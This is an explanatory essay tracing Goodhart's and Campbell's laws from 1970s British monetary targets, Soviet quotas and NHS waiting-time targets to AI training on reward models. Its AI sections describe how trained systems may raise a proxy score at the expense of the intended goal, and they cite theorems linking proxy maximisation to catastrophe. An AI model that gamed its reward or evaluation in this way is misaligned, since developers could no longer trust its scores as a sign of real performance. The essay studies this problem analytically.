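# Goodhart's law from monetary policy and bureaucratic quotas to optimization pressure in AI

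## What do Goodhart's and Campbell's laws say, and what is in dispute about their use in AI?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once somebody relies on it to control an outcome. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975, about monetary policy. Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated in the same decade, is that the more weight officials put on a number when evaluating public programmes, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. Both laws came from watching people and institutions respond to targets. Researchers in artificial intelligence now use Goodhart's law to predict that a system trained to score well on an imperfect measure may end up raising its score at the expense of what the measure was meant to represent. It is not obvious that experience with bankers and schoolteachers justifies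 a prediction about machines, and some of the people who make the prediction do not rely on that experience.

### From a regularity to any measure

Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, proposed at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." He was referring to relationships between the quantity of money and incomes and prices, many of which had held until central banks began using them to guide policy, then broke down. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, distinguishes the law from the familiar warning about spurious correlations. The law concerns significant relationships that depend heavily on the institutions operating when the data were gathered. Using such a relationship for control can change how those institutions behave, so that the old data no longer describe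 current conditions.

In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account posted on a central banking blog, Goodhart calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line". He says it rested only on some limited observation, unlike the Lucas critique, which had a theory behind it. The critique is the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people adapt to a new policy, so relationships estimated under the old one mislead. Goodhart still believes his law contains the core of the critique, because people under a new control usually have a reason to adjust their behaviour to it. He also blames the authorities, who like to show that they have met their targets and may ignore manipulation when they see it.

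Goodhart explains his law by people and their incentives, but his statement of it mentions neither. Hood and Piotrowska point out in *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers* that even the word "gaming" was absent from the original formulation. A reader who has only that statement can take it as a claim about statistics, true of any regularity under any kind of pressure, and much of the later disagreement comes from this.

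Campbell's wording leaves no such room. In the form that Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, quote, the more anyone uses a "quantitative social indicator" for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". Heavier use also makes the indicator likelier to warp the very social processes that officials adopted it to track. There are two claims here. The number stops being informative, and the activity behind it gets worse as well, which is a stronger thing to say than Goodhart said. Both claims are about society. Campbell's indicator is social, so is the process it monitors, and corruption is something people do. (Manheim and Garrabrant add that Campbell arguably has scholarly precedence, though Goodhart's name is the one that stuck.)

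Most people know a different wording, from a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hood and Piotrowska trace her version to Keith Hoskin, who wrote on accountability a year earlier, and Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart* describes it as an adaptation and generalisation of Goodhart's. Her version is more general because it covers any single measure, whereas Goodhart's concerns a relationship between two quantities. It also omits his "tend to" and Campbell's word "social". Read literally, it applies equally to a school grade, a hospital waiting time and a neural network's test score, but it gives no reason why it should be true of any of them.

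The phrasing changed again in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* gives the standard definition as a proxy for some value ceasing to be a good proxy when it becomes "the target of optimization pressure". Goodhart's own sentence also mentioned pressure, by which he meant a central bank trying to control an economy full of people. In AI, the word can mean an algorithm adjusting numbers.

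### Goal, proxy and pressure

Suppose an education authority wants children to read well, so its goal, V, is their reading ability. It cannot observe this directly in thousands of children, so it sets a yearly test and uses the score as a proxy, U. If ability and score are on a common scale, the error is the difference X = U − V. This error can come from lucky guesses, a bad night's sleep, or a passage about horses given to a child who rides.

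Now the authority begins to reward schools for their scores. This makes it a regulator, the party that sets the proxy and acts on it. The optimization pressure is how strongly rewards depend on scores. In the simplest version, which Manheim and Garrabrant use for their definitions, the regulator picks a threshold c and keeps only the cases where U ≥ c, so raising c raises the pressure. Bonuses, dismissals and repeated small adjustments also apply pressure.

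A teacher who knows how the authority will use her students' scores, and whose salary is at stake, is a strategic agent. She may drill her class on old papers or, in a bad case, correct the answer sheets herself. A colleague may do neither and still get high scores because her class had a lucky day. If the authority promotes the teachers with the highest scores, it will promote some who were lucky, and their next classes will probably do worse than it expected. The scores are an unreliable proxy in both cases, but only the first teacher changed her behavior because of how they would be used.

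### Training on a score

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Developers train it rather than write rules for its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that matters most here, the network produces an output, such as a move in a game or an answer to a question, and the output receives a score. An algorithm then changes the numbers slightly to make high-scoring outputs more probable. After many repetitions, the result is a policy, the rule that determines what the system does.

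The score can come from the points in a game or from automatic tests that software has to pass. For qualities such as helpfulness, it has to come from people, who are slow and expensive. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human ratings and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. The first network then trains against the predictions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accurately describes the system as maximising "a model of human judgement rather than the judgement itself". The predictions may differ from the ratings, and the ratings may differ from what the raters would want on reflection.

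Most parts of the school example have counterparts in AI training. The developer is the regulator, good answers are the goal, the reward model's output is the proxy, and training applies far more pressure than any education authority could. The strategic agent has a less clear counterpart. A training algorithm arithmetically reinforces whatever scores well, with no stake in the result and no awareness of the measure. The network it produces might come to contain information about how developers score it and act on that information, but this would have to be shown for the particular network.

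None of this yet implies that training on a proxy goes wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the minimal point in symbols. A positive correlation between U and V in some reference population describes cases as they occurred, not the expected values E[U] and E[V] that a given policy would produce. Whatever that correlation is, a policy that maximizes E[U] need not maximize E[V], though it might still do rather well on V. The same work says that the known mechanisms "do not imply that every proxy becomes harmful", which is a much weaker claim than Strathern's sentence.

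### Four mechanisms under one name

Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, argued in 2017 that people were using Goodhart's name for at least four different things. He and David Manheim, who works on policy, developed the list in a 2018 paper. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper*, illustrates all four with examples from basketball.

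- Regressional Goodhart: selecting for a high proxy also selects for error, so the goal falls short of what the proxy suggests. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good as the best player, whose height MIRI gives as 6′3″.
- Extremal Goodhart: at extreme values of the proxy, its relation to the goal differs from the one that held in ordinary cases. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.
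- Causal Goodhart: changing the proxy by intervention fails to change the goal, because the proxy did not cause it. Somebody who wants to be taller notices that tall people play well and starts practising. (Height is the goal here and skill the proxy, the reverse of the other examples.)
- Adversarial Goodhart: an agent with other aims exploits the regulator's use of the proxy. Aspiring professionals who know that teams select for height can lie about theirs.

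Only the liars are strategic agents. A scout who picked Wadlow on height alone would have been wrong even though Wadlow was not trying to deceive the scout. Applying the law to AI requires finding something in the machine that acts strategically, as the liars do, if the law means adversarial Goodhart, but not if it means regressional Goodhart.

Manheim and Garrabrant write that nobody had formally laid out the older terms, so their own categories "do not match what was originally discussed". They place Campbell's law closest to one form of the adversarial mechanism, in which agents act on their knowledge of the regulator's metric. They also note that the mechanisms often occur together. An AI paper that cites Goodhart's law may therefore be referring to any of the four mechanisms, or several, and an experiment that demonstrates one is not evidence for the others.

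### The dispute

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) gathers cases from economics, academia, machine learning and ecology, and presents two possibilities, that the cases have only "superficial similarities" or that they derive from "some fundamental unifying mechanism". A slightly finer division helps for AI, because a claim can pass from one field to another by resemblance, through a shared formal model, or by deduction.

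The most common argument is from resemblance. A writer lists cases in which people spoiled a measure, observes that an AI case looks similar, and expects it to go the same way. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues roughly this way, moving from Goodhart's monetary statistics through Strathern to AI benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions on which developers compare their systems. It finds a "common structure" in the failures and lists three ways a benchmark score can lose its meaning: training data that include the test items, selective reporting, and tuning to the tastes of raters. The list is sensible but mixed. Selective reporting is something companies do, and Campbell would have recognised it, but test items can end up in a training set without anyone intending it.

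In *Models and Analogies in Science*, published in the 1960s, the British philosopher of science Mary Hesse distinguished between material and formal analogies, a distinction that clarifies what such an argument needs. In a material analogy, the things compared have similar properties, and similar causes connect those properties. Echoes are like reflections, and loudness is like brightness, so a physicist who knows how sound behaves has some reason to expect light to behave similarly. In a formal analogy, the two fields satisfy the same equations but need have nothing else in common. For example, a pendulum and an electrical circuit can oscillate according to the same equation.

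An argument from resemblance, also called a material analogy, is only as strong as the similarity in the features that caused the outcome. If schools went wrong because teachers understood the scoring and had careers to protect, the analogy extends to a neural network only if the network is like a teacher in those respects, and using the word "rewarded" for both does not show that it is.

A shared formal model is Hesse's other kind of analogy. In MIRI's account of regressional Goodhart, for example, we select for large values of a proxy U = V + X, where V is the true goal and X is noise. U could be a pupil's score or a reward model's output, but the equation applies to both only if its assumptions about X hold in both. They have to be checked separately, since the noise in a school test may behave quite differently from the errors of a neural network.

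A deductive argument derives the failure from premises known to hold of the AI system, and takes only the law's name from the history of central banking. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a theorem as a formalisation of Goodhart's law. According to the theorem, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the expected value of a proxy reward will bring about catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits of information about the true reward. The paper also proves, under a further condition, that for any amount of information there is some proxy with which a sufficiently constrained agent does better than the present state of affairs. Anyone who wants to apply either result to a real system has to know whether that system meets the result's conditions.

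Goodhart himself has written about machine learning. In *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) study a prediction formula that a developer fits to clean data and then applies to people who can alter their own inputs at a known cost. For example, loan applicants might tidy up their accounts before a lender assesses them. The remedy they derive, for some kinds of cost, is to judge each candidate formula on the data as people would have manipulated them in response to that formula. Goodhart's law applies directly here because the strategic agents are still human, and the machine is in the regulator's role. The result therefore does not cover a network that is itself under pressure to score well, which is the case that worries alignment researchers.

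Others have asked when the law applies. Majka and El-Mhamdi, in *The Strong, weak and benign Goodhart’s law*, observe that belief in the law grew with the experimental evidence, although the law had no formal statement. The philosophical paper *Against proxy* grants that proxies leave out part of what people value, but it also points to their advantages, such as making a decision possible when the true values are too complicated to measure. It asks when maximising proxies leads to bad outcomes. This seems the right question, and the answer may well differ among the four mechanisms.

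The three readings call for different evidence. AI systems that fail as people do, and for similar reasons, would support the resemblance reading. One example would be a system that exploits a test when it has information about the scoring and stops when developers remove that information. If systems without such information failed just as often, the comparison to the teacher would explain nothing. More examples would not settle the question either way, because people who collect Goodhart stories record failures and leave out the proxies that kept working.

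To test a shared model in AI, researchers would need to check its assumptions by measuring how large errors are distributed in an actual reward model, whether those errors are independent of the goal, and whether training pushes outputs outside the range in which anyone has compared the proxy with human judgement. The shared model should then predict quantities such as how much a given amount of optimization pressure advances the goal and at what point, if any, more pressure starts to harm it. A model that fails this test in AI could still work well for schools.

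A deductive claim needs a valid proof and separate evidence that its premises describe systems people build. Experiments cannot strengthen the proof, but they can show whether real systems meet the theorem's conditions. If a system does not meet them, the theorem gives no reason to expect either trouble or safety from it.

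## What happened to the monetary targets of the 1970s?

In 1959 an official inquiry into the British monetary system, the Radcliffe Committee, advised the authorities to base policy on interest rates and treated control of the quantity of money as incidental. In 1976 the British government announced a target for the quantity of money. Between those dates, economists at the Bank of England estimated equations linking money to incomes and interest rates. The equations fitted the data well until late 1971, when the equation for the most closely watched measure of money failed badly. Goodhart was generalising from this failure and similar ones abroad when he made his remark in Sydney.

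### Why central banks turned to money

A central bank that wants low inflation cannot set prices directly. It sets a short-term interest rate, and prices often take a year or more to respond. An intermediate target is a quantity that responds sooner and is supposed to indicate where inflation is heading. In the 1970s central banks used the growth of the money stock as their intermediate target, a proxy for future inflation.

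The Bank of England's *Reflections on the conduct of monetary policy* (1978), a lecture by its governor, Gordon Richardson, explains why faster inflation made it difficult to judge policy by interest rates. A nominal interest rate consists of the inflation people expect plus a real rate. A loan at 10% is expensive if the borrower expects prices to rise by 3% a year and very cheap if he expects 15%. Nobody can observe these expectations, but officials could measure the money supply.

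Central banks could measure the money supply in several ways. M1 covered notes, coins and bank deposits that customers could withdraw on demand. M3 added deposits that earned interest for a fixed term, including certificates of deposit (tradable receipts for large sums left with a bank), and deposits in foreign currency. £M3 was M3 without the foreign currency deposits. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law*, his entry for an encyclopedia of central banking, that each country tended to choose the measure that had so far had the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes.

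### The equation

People hold money to pay for things, and in doing so they give up the interest they could earn elsewhere. The amount they want should therefore rise with incomes and prices and fall with interest rates. Hacche (1974), in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a Bank of England research paper, wrote this as an equation in logarithms. With only one interest rate, it is

ln M* = a₀ + a₁ ln Y + ln P + a₃ ln(1 + r)

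where M* is the money people want to hold, Y is real income, P is the price level and r is the interest rate on other assets. The coefficient on prices is one because people should want twice as much money if every price doubles. Actual holdings catch up with desired holdings gradually, closing a fixed share of the gap each quarter. For M3, Hacche estimated that share at about 36%. A 1% rise in real income raised M3 by 0.16% in the same quarter and by 0.45% in the end.

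To use the equation for control, an official would choose a rate of money growth compatible with lower inflation, plug in an income forecast, and solve for the interest rate at which the public would want to hold that much money. As Goodhart (2007), in *Whatever became of the Monetary Aggregates?*, points out, a central bank that sets interest rates leaves the money stock to be determined by everything else in the equation. The method therefore worked only if the coefficients were stable. In 1972 another Bank economist, Lionel Price, judged equations of this type accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy".

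### The 1971 reform

By then the Bank had already changed the system that produced the data. Through much of the 1960s it had put ceilings on bank lending. The large clearing banks, meanwhile, ran an officially tolerated cartel and all paid depositors 2% below the Bank's rate. A consultative document of May 1971, *Competition and Credit Control*, proposed to end both the ceilings and the cartel. According to Chrystal and Capie (2020), in *The Money Study Group at Fifty and Counting*, every bank would instead hold reserve assets worth 12.5% of its sterling deposits, and the cost of credit would determine who got it. The new system began in September.

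Goodhart had foreseen some of the trouble. In his memoir *Competition and Credit Control* (Goodhart, 2014), named after the reform, he quotes his February 1971 warning that M3 would mislead the Bank after the change and that M1 would be a better guide. The paper that went to the Treasury toned this down. It also offered some reassurance, arguing that removing ceilings should have no significant effect on M3 because Goodhart and his colleague Andrew Crockett had found in their regressions that imposing them had none. Goodhart now says that this might have been right if the cartel had stayed.

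Hacche fitted his equations to data from the end of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to forecast the next ten quarters. The M3 forecasts were too low in nine of those quarters. In eight, the error was more than twice the equation's standard error, which should happen by chance about one time in twenty. The M1 forecasts missed by that much only twice. Between the third quarter of 1971 and the first of 1974, M1 grew by about 20% and M3 by about 75%. M3 had looked like the safer choice because its equation had a standard error of 0.95% over the original period, against 1.35% for M1.

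### What broke it

Hacche considers three kinds of explanation: the equation may have left out something important, the estimates may have been biased, or behaviour may have changed. He thinks each may have contributed but puts most weight on the last. Once the cartel ended, the clearing banks began to compete for large deposits. Certificates of deposit held outside the banks grew from £420 million to £1,470 million in fifteen months. These counted towards M3 but not M1, which fits the pattern of errors. Canada had freed its banks in a similar way in 1967, and its money stock afterwards behaved much as Britain's did.

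In his memoir, Goodhart identifies the missing variable more exactly as the spread between the lending rate and the deposit rate. Most large companies had both a bank deposit and an unused overdraft, and they chose between them according to this spread. The cartel had kept it constant for the whole period covered by the data. Suppose the true equation contains an extra term c·s, where s is the spread. If s never moves, c·s is part of the constant, and it disappears when the equation is estimated on changes from one quarter to the next, as Hacche's was. The Bank therefore could not have estimated c from British data from the cartel years, however much it collected. After 1971 the banks competed for business by narrowing the spread, which at times went negative. Companies could then borrow from one bank, deposit the money in another and keep the difference. This trade, known as the merry-go-round,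 increased M3 each time a company did it.

The company treasurers were responding to two interest rates, and would have made the same trade if nobody at the Bank had ever looked at M3. Their behaviour therefore mostly does not look like a strategic response of the kind that teachers make to a test. The trade was also only part of the problem. An official study of six months in 1973, which Goodhart quotes, put M3 about £1,000 million above forecast and attributed perhaps a third of the discrepancy to the merry-go-round.

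Hacche mentions something closer to gaming. Customers who feared that the old lending controls would return may have drawn on their overdrafts while they could, though he says the scale of this precautionary borrowing is unknown. Goodhart describes the same habit under the earlier ceilings, when the prospect of tighter control gave borrowers a reason to use their credit facilities sooner. In both cases, borrowing in anticipation of controls made the regulator's job harder.

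The oil shock came in the last quarter of 1973, after seven of the eight significant errors in the M3 forecasts, so it cannot explain most of them. Some economists argued that the equation was sound and that the authorities had created more money than people wanted to hold. Hacche replies that the excess should then have appeared in M1 as well. His own explanation is also incomplete. He added the interest rate on certificates of deposit to the M3 equation and re-estimated it on data to the end of 1972. The new variable was significant, but the long-run effect of income roughly doubled, so the equation had changed in ways that the new variable did not explain.

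Deregulation therefore seems to have caused most of the failure, by allowing a variable to change that the old rules had kept steady. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the econometric error, because omitting the variable did no harm until the policy changed. Nobody has quantified how much each contributed, and the evidence probably does not allow it.

### The targets themselves

Britain published its first monetary target in July 1976, a year after Goodhart's remark, according to *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (Hotson, 2010). Hotson joined the Bank of England as a junior economist in the late 1970s. Historians disagree about whether the Bank had an unpublished objective from 1971. In his lecture, Richardson said only that money growth was an internal aim after 1973.

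| Date | Aggregate | Target growth |
|---|---|---|
| July 1976 | M3 | about 12% for 1976–77 |
| December 1976 | £M3 | 9–13% for 1976–77 |
| April 1977 | £M3 | 9–13% for 1977–78 |
| April 1978 | £M3 | 8–12% for the year ahead |
| March 1980 | £M3 | 7–11% for 1980–81, falling to 4–8% for 1983–84 |

The British monetary targets of the 1970s were all for broad money. Popular accounts often get this wrong. Dan Davies's essay *goodhart as epistemologist*, for example, says that Goodhart's law was about targets for M0, which is roughly cash plus the banks' balances at the Bank of England.

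Hotson insists that the targets never rested on an econometric model. An internal study in 1977 looked again for a usable M3 equation and found none. Officials worked instead from an accounting identity, in which the growth of £M3 equals government borrowing, minus sales of government bonds outside the banks, plus sterling bank lending and flows from abroad. An identity is true by definition, so it cannot break down. This one appealed because it tied the money supply to the government's deficit, and so gave ministers a reason to hold down spending. Aled Davies's *The Evolution of British Monetarism* (2012) stresses the financial markets, where investors had come to judge governments by the money figures. In the sterling crisis of 1976, the government needed to regain their confidence.

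This makes the £M3 targets a poor test of Goodhart's sentence, because the authorities were not relying on an estimated regularity of the kind he meant. They did rely on a looser belief that fast growth in £M3 meant policy was too lax, and this failed them in 1980. Interest rates had reached a record 17% the previous November, and critics blamed the policy for a recession, yet £M3 kept growing faster than its target. The government cut rates anyway and conceded that the money supply had been a "wayward mistress".

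Goodhart's point that the authorities also change their behaviour is well supported here, partly by evidence from his own career. In November 1973 the prime minister, Edward Heath, wanted slower money growth without higher interest rates. Goodhart devised a penalty for banks that bid for extra interest-bearing deposits. A colleague named it the corset because it was an external constraint that concealed internal flab. Goodhart says he wrote the proposal "in a deeply cynical spirit". Hotson remembers his managers agonising over how to draw the chart of money growth against target to best effect while keeping it believable.

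Goodhart's encyclopedia entry says he was most struck that the relationships seemed to break down worst for the aggregates that countries had chosen as targets. Britain alone cannot show this, because M3 was both the officially favoured aggregate and the one most exposed to deregulation. Canada's central bank, by comparison, targeted narrow money, and Goodhart's entry credits its governor, Gerald Bouey, with the quip that the targets had abandoned the bank, not the other way round. If the relationship broke down in each country for the aggregate it had chosen, the deregulation of interest-bearing deposits cannot be the whole explanation.

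A more mundane possibility is regressional Goodhart. The aggregate with the best record probably owed some of that record to luck. This would explain a large fall in its performance after it was chosen, but not why it ended up worse than the others. The entry gives no figures that would show which of these happened.

### The Lucas critique

Lucas published his critique in 1976. A small example about money shows how the derivation works. Let m and p be the logarithms of the money stock and the price level, so that m − p measures real money holdings, and leave out income and constants. People hold less money when they expect its value to fall:

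m − p = −α πᵉ

πᵉ = ρπ, so m − p = −αρπ

Here π is this year's inflation and πᵉ is what people expect for next year. The coefficient α describes how strongly expected inflation discourages them from holding money, and ρ is the share of this year's inflation that usually carries over into the next. The central bank's policy determines ρ, and people have learned it from experience.

An economist who compares money holdings with current inflation can estimate the product αρ, but not α or ρ separately. If α is 2 and ρ is 0.9, the estimate is 1.8, and five extra points of inflation are associated with real money holdings about 9% lower. Suppose the central bank then starts to stamp out inflation quickly, so that ρ falls to 0.2. Once people have noticed, the same five points reduce their holdings by only about 2%. The old equation still predicts 9%, so it is now badly wrong, even though α, which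 describes what people want, has not changed.

People in the example only have to form sensible expectations. Nobody cheats or needs to know that the economist's equation exists. There is dispute about how sensible people's expectations are. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) accepts that people will not keep making the same systematic mistake forever, but he calls it "ridiculous" to assume that everyone knows the true model of the economy. The example needs only the first, weaker assumption, at least once the new policy has lasted long enough for people to learn from it.

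According to Steele, the critique also implies a solution, which is to build people's likely reaction into the model and rely on the relationships that a change of policy does not affect. In the example, this means estimating α separately and working out ρ for each policy under consideration. Goodhart's sentence implies no such solution, and Steele suspects that Goodhart overstated his case for effect.

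The M3 equation failed in the way Lucas described, but for a different reason. Its coefficients held only under the old policy because they depended on a spread that the cartel had fixed, not on anyone's expectations. An equation can evidently depend on the policy regime even without the forward-looking behavior that Lucas's argument assumes.

### How general is the law?

Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity" will "tend to" collapse when it is used for control, but some regularities have survived a great deal of such pressure. The blog essay *Two versions of Goodhart's Law* gives the example that populations that washed their hands more had less communicable disease. Governments then made food workers wash their hands and had schools teach hand-washing, and the correlation still holds. Similarly, people drive less when petrol is expensive, even when a tax is the cause.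 Because Goodhart said only "tend to", no single counterexample refutes him, but his law does not help anyone predict which regularities will last.

Washing removes germs whatever the reason for it, and a driver pays the same at the pump whether the money goes to an oil company or the state. Steele's illustration of Goodhart's law has no such causal connection. Sales of wedding rings in April predict weddings in June and births a year or so later, but if a government restricted ring sales, couples would still marry and have children.

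A statistical regularity can also disappear because control has worked. The blog essay alludes to this argument, known as economist Milton Friedman's thermostat. In a well-heated house, the boiler burns more fuel on cold days and the indoor temperature hardly moves. Someone comparing the two would find no correlation and might conclude that the boiler did nothing. Similarly, if a central bank offset every threat to stable prices, its interest rate would show no correlation with inflation. This can hardly be what happened in Britain, where inflation peaked at more than 25% in the mid-1970s, but a vanished correlation is still weak evidence that a policy failed.

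Dan Davies uses a thermostat to make a different point. A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure. The number of smallpox infections likewise remained a good measure of progress against smallpox. Davies reads Goodhart's law as a warning about steering a complex system by a proxy for something inside it that one cannot observe, and his remedy is to target the thing one cares about. He treats gaming as a separate and wider problem. His reading describes well what went wrong with M3 and excludes the easy counterexamples, but it also makes the law much narrower than Strathern's sentence about measures and targets.

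In his 2007 lecture, Goodhart says that people have credited him "without much justification" with undermining monetarism. He notes that money growth and inflation have continued to move together over long periods, under many different monetary regimes, even though the short-run relationship is unreliable. Central banks now mostly target inflation directly, as Davies recommends. Goodhart doubts that they measure it correctly, because a price index may leave out rises in the price of assets such as houses, which would make the index itself a proxy for inflation.

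## What happened when planners and public services rewarded measured results?

Unlike the company treasurers who helped break the Bank of England's money equation, the people in Donald Campbell's examples had a strong reason to care what was being measured, because a number decided their pay, budget or promotion. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) is mainly about how governments can find out whether their social programmes work. Campbell's law takes up a few pages near the end, where he calls his evidence for it "predominantly anecdotal" but says he takes it seriously.

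### Campbell's cases

One anecdote concerns the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that a police force solves. Police under pressure to raise it could delay recording a complaint until they had solved the crime. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick had also found that a burglar caught in the act could earn a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and he believed that many of these confessions were false. The confessions raised the clearance rate, but when one was false, the police presumably stopped looking for the real burglar.

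When an employment office judged its staff by the number of cases they handled, the staff hurried their interviews. When staff were rated on placements instead, they concentrated on the people who were easiest to place, which Campbell calls "creaming". In Texarkana, private contractors who taught struggling pupils were paid according to each pupil's gains on an achievement test, and they taught the answers to questions on that test. They defended this by saying that everyone had agreed to define the goal as a higher test score.

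The American military in Vietnam had wildly inflated estimates of enemy casualties, so it switched to counting only bodies left on the battlefield, which was more conservative and easier to verify. Commanders then used the count to rate individual units, and having bodies to count became a goal in itself. Campbell thought this contributed to the massacre at My Lai.

Campbell picked all these cases because they were failures. He comes closest to a comparison when he discusses votes and census returns in Chicago. Officials guarded the vote with elaborate precautions and the census with hardly any, yet people trusted the census more, and Campbell thought they were right to. Votes had long determined who got jobs and money, while nobody had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote.

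Another of Campbell's examples fits his claim less well. He lists the American cost-of-living index among the numbers that governments already relied on for decisions, but a few pages later he says it seems relatively immune to distortion. If heavier use were enough to corrupt an indicator, this one should have been corrupted early. The index probably resisted distortion because the people who collected the prices gained nothing from a high or low figure. Campbell wanted researchers to study such arrangements, and he noted that an outside evaluator caught the Texarkana contractors.

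There is a small dispute over who deserves credit for the law. Campbell presented a version of his paper in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, the year before Goodhart spoke in Sydney. Jeffery Rodamar argued for Campbell's priority in the magazine *Significance* in 2018, and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, says that the two men noticed the problem independently, Campbell first. But Campbell revised the paper after Visegrád, since the printed version cites work from 1975, so the talk may not have contained the famous sentence. The observation is also older than either man's version. Campbell cites a 1956 essay on the harm done by performance measures and a literature on Soviet factories that goes back to 1954.

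### Soviet plans

Soviet ministries gave every factory a plan and judged its director by how much of it he fulfilled. Nove (1958), in *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry*, called the measures of fulfilment success indicators. These were usually the weight, number or rouble value of the factory's output. According to Campbell, all of these had been useful summaries of productivity before they became official goals. Once they were goals, a factory with a plan in tons favoured its heaviest products, and one with a plan in units favoured whatever was easiest to make. A plan in roubles encouraged directors to make one product all year to avoid stopping to retool.

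The economist Joseph Berliner, who interviewed former Soviet managers for *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), found that missing the monthly plan by 1% could cost a factory director a bonus worth 20 to 50% of his basic salary. Directors had much less to gain from beating the plan by a wide margin, because planners set the next target by looking at the last result, a practice Berliner called the ratchet. Suppose a factory has a plan of 100 tons and could make 120. If the director makes 120, he gets his bonus, but next year's plan will be about 120, and one late coal delivery could make him miss it. If he makes 102, he gets nearly the same bonus and keeps spare capacity for a bad month.

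In *Russia*, the Marxist writer Tony Cliff cites an example from a 1955 Soviet construction newspaper. A brick plant had cut its bricks' oven time to 9.8 hours, when the industry average was 12.4, and the planners set its next target at 9.7. The plant then ran short of raw materials, missed the plan, and was officially listed as a laggard, though it still got more out of its equipment than other plants of its kind. Setting targets this way gave directors a reason to hide how fast their plants could work.

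When directors hid capacity, their output figures were still accurate, but the planner did not know how much the factory could make, which he needed to know to plan at all. Other directors falsified the output figures by adding fictional goods, which Russians called *pripiski*, or "add-ons". In *Forging Success*, the economic historian Mark Harrison (2010) searched court and Communist Party files that had been closed in Soviet times and found 59 summaries of trials from 1946–47 and 88 substantiated party investigations from 1943 to 1962.

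One of the milder frauds took place at a tank factory in Cheliabinsk in 1943. The director told Moscow on 31 August that he had fulfilled the month's plan, though the factory didn't finish August's tanks until 15 September. That left too little time for September's tanks, so he borrowed time from October as well. The scheme probably failed because the factory won third prize in a national competition, and workers who knew the truth began to grumble. At the end of 1960, officials in the same city accepted 36 blocks of flats as complete, though they had no floors, plaster or water supply, and some had no roof.

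The frauds in Harrison's files covered an average shortfall of 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party investigations. Émigrés had told Western researchers that small deceptions were routine and large ones too dangerous to be common. Harrison's averages include only detected cases that officials thought worth writing up, so they are weak evidence about the typical factory. But they show that large frauds were possible, often with help. The average party investigation involved five people, and one involved 76.

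Nove argued that managers' exaggeration of output need not matter much to anyone studying growth. If they exaggerate by about the same proportion every year, the reported level of output is wrong but its growth rate is right. He called this the law of equal cheating. Scores from a test or a reward model could likewise be compared over time if their error never changed.

Harrison's cases, however, cluster in the war, in 1952 and above all in 1960. He reads the clusters as real waves of cheating rather than crackdowns, because years with more cases also had larger frauds, and a crackdown should have caught more trivial ones. The last wave followed Nikita Khrushchev's campaign of December 1958 to match American meat consumption, which required deliveries to rise from 8 million tons to more than 20 million within a few years. The party secretary in Riazan promised spectacular increases, and other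 regions copied him. They slaughtered breeding stock and counted the same meat several times as it moved between provinces. The Riazan secretary eventually shot himself. With fewer than five cases a year, the evidence is thin, but it fits Campbell's claim that more pressure brings more corruption.

The factory in a famous story about Soviet quotas may never have existed, and the story's giant nail comes from satire. In the story, a factory manager with a quota by number made millions of tiny nails, then got a quota by weight and made one enormous nail. Contributors to Skeptics Stack Exchange, a forum for checking popular claims, traced the enormous nail to a cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*, apparently from 1954. In the cartoon, the nail hangs from a crane, and when a worker asks who needs it, an official replies that the important thing is to have fulfilled the plan. In 1957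 *Newsweek* reported as fact that a factory in Kuibyshev had switched from making only small nails to making only large ones, but it named no source that anyone has been able to check. Campbell used a less exaggerated version of the story as an illustration. Soviet planners did set quotas by weight, and the forum also cites a documented case of a plant that avoided making better chemical equipment because the better equipment was lighter.

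### Hospitals, classrooms and rats

From 2001 to 2005, the government gave every English NHS trust, the public body that runs a hospital or an ambulance service, a yearly rating of zero to three stars. Trusts that missed a few key targets, mostly about waiting times, got a low rating. Six of the twelve chief executives whose hospitals received no stars in the first year lost their jobs. In *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006), Bevan and Hood describe the system as naming and shaming. In a longer article, *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), they compare it with Soviet planning and say it assumed that a part of performance can stand for the whole and that measurement problems and gaming do not matter.

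Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the ratings covered them, some managed only about 40%. About a year afterward, the worst managed nearly 70%. Inspectors also found that about a third of the services had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. In 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting the records of nearly 6,000 patients. Bristol Eye Hospital didn't need to falsify records, because the target covered only new patients and the hospital could make room for them by postponing follow-up appointments. A consultant there estimated that at least 25 people lost some of their sight over two years because of the delays.

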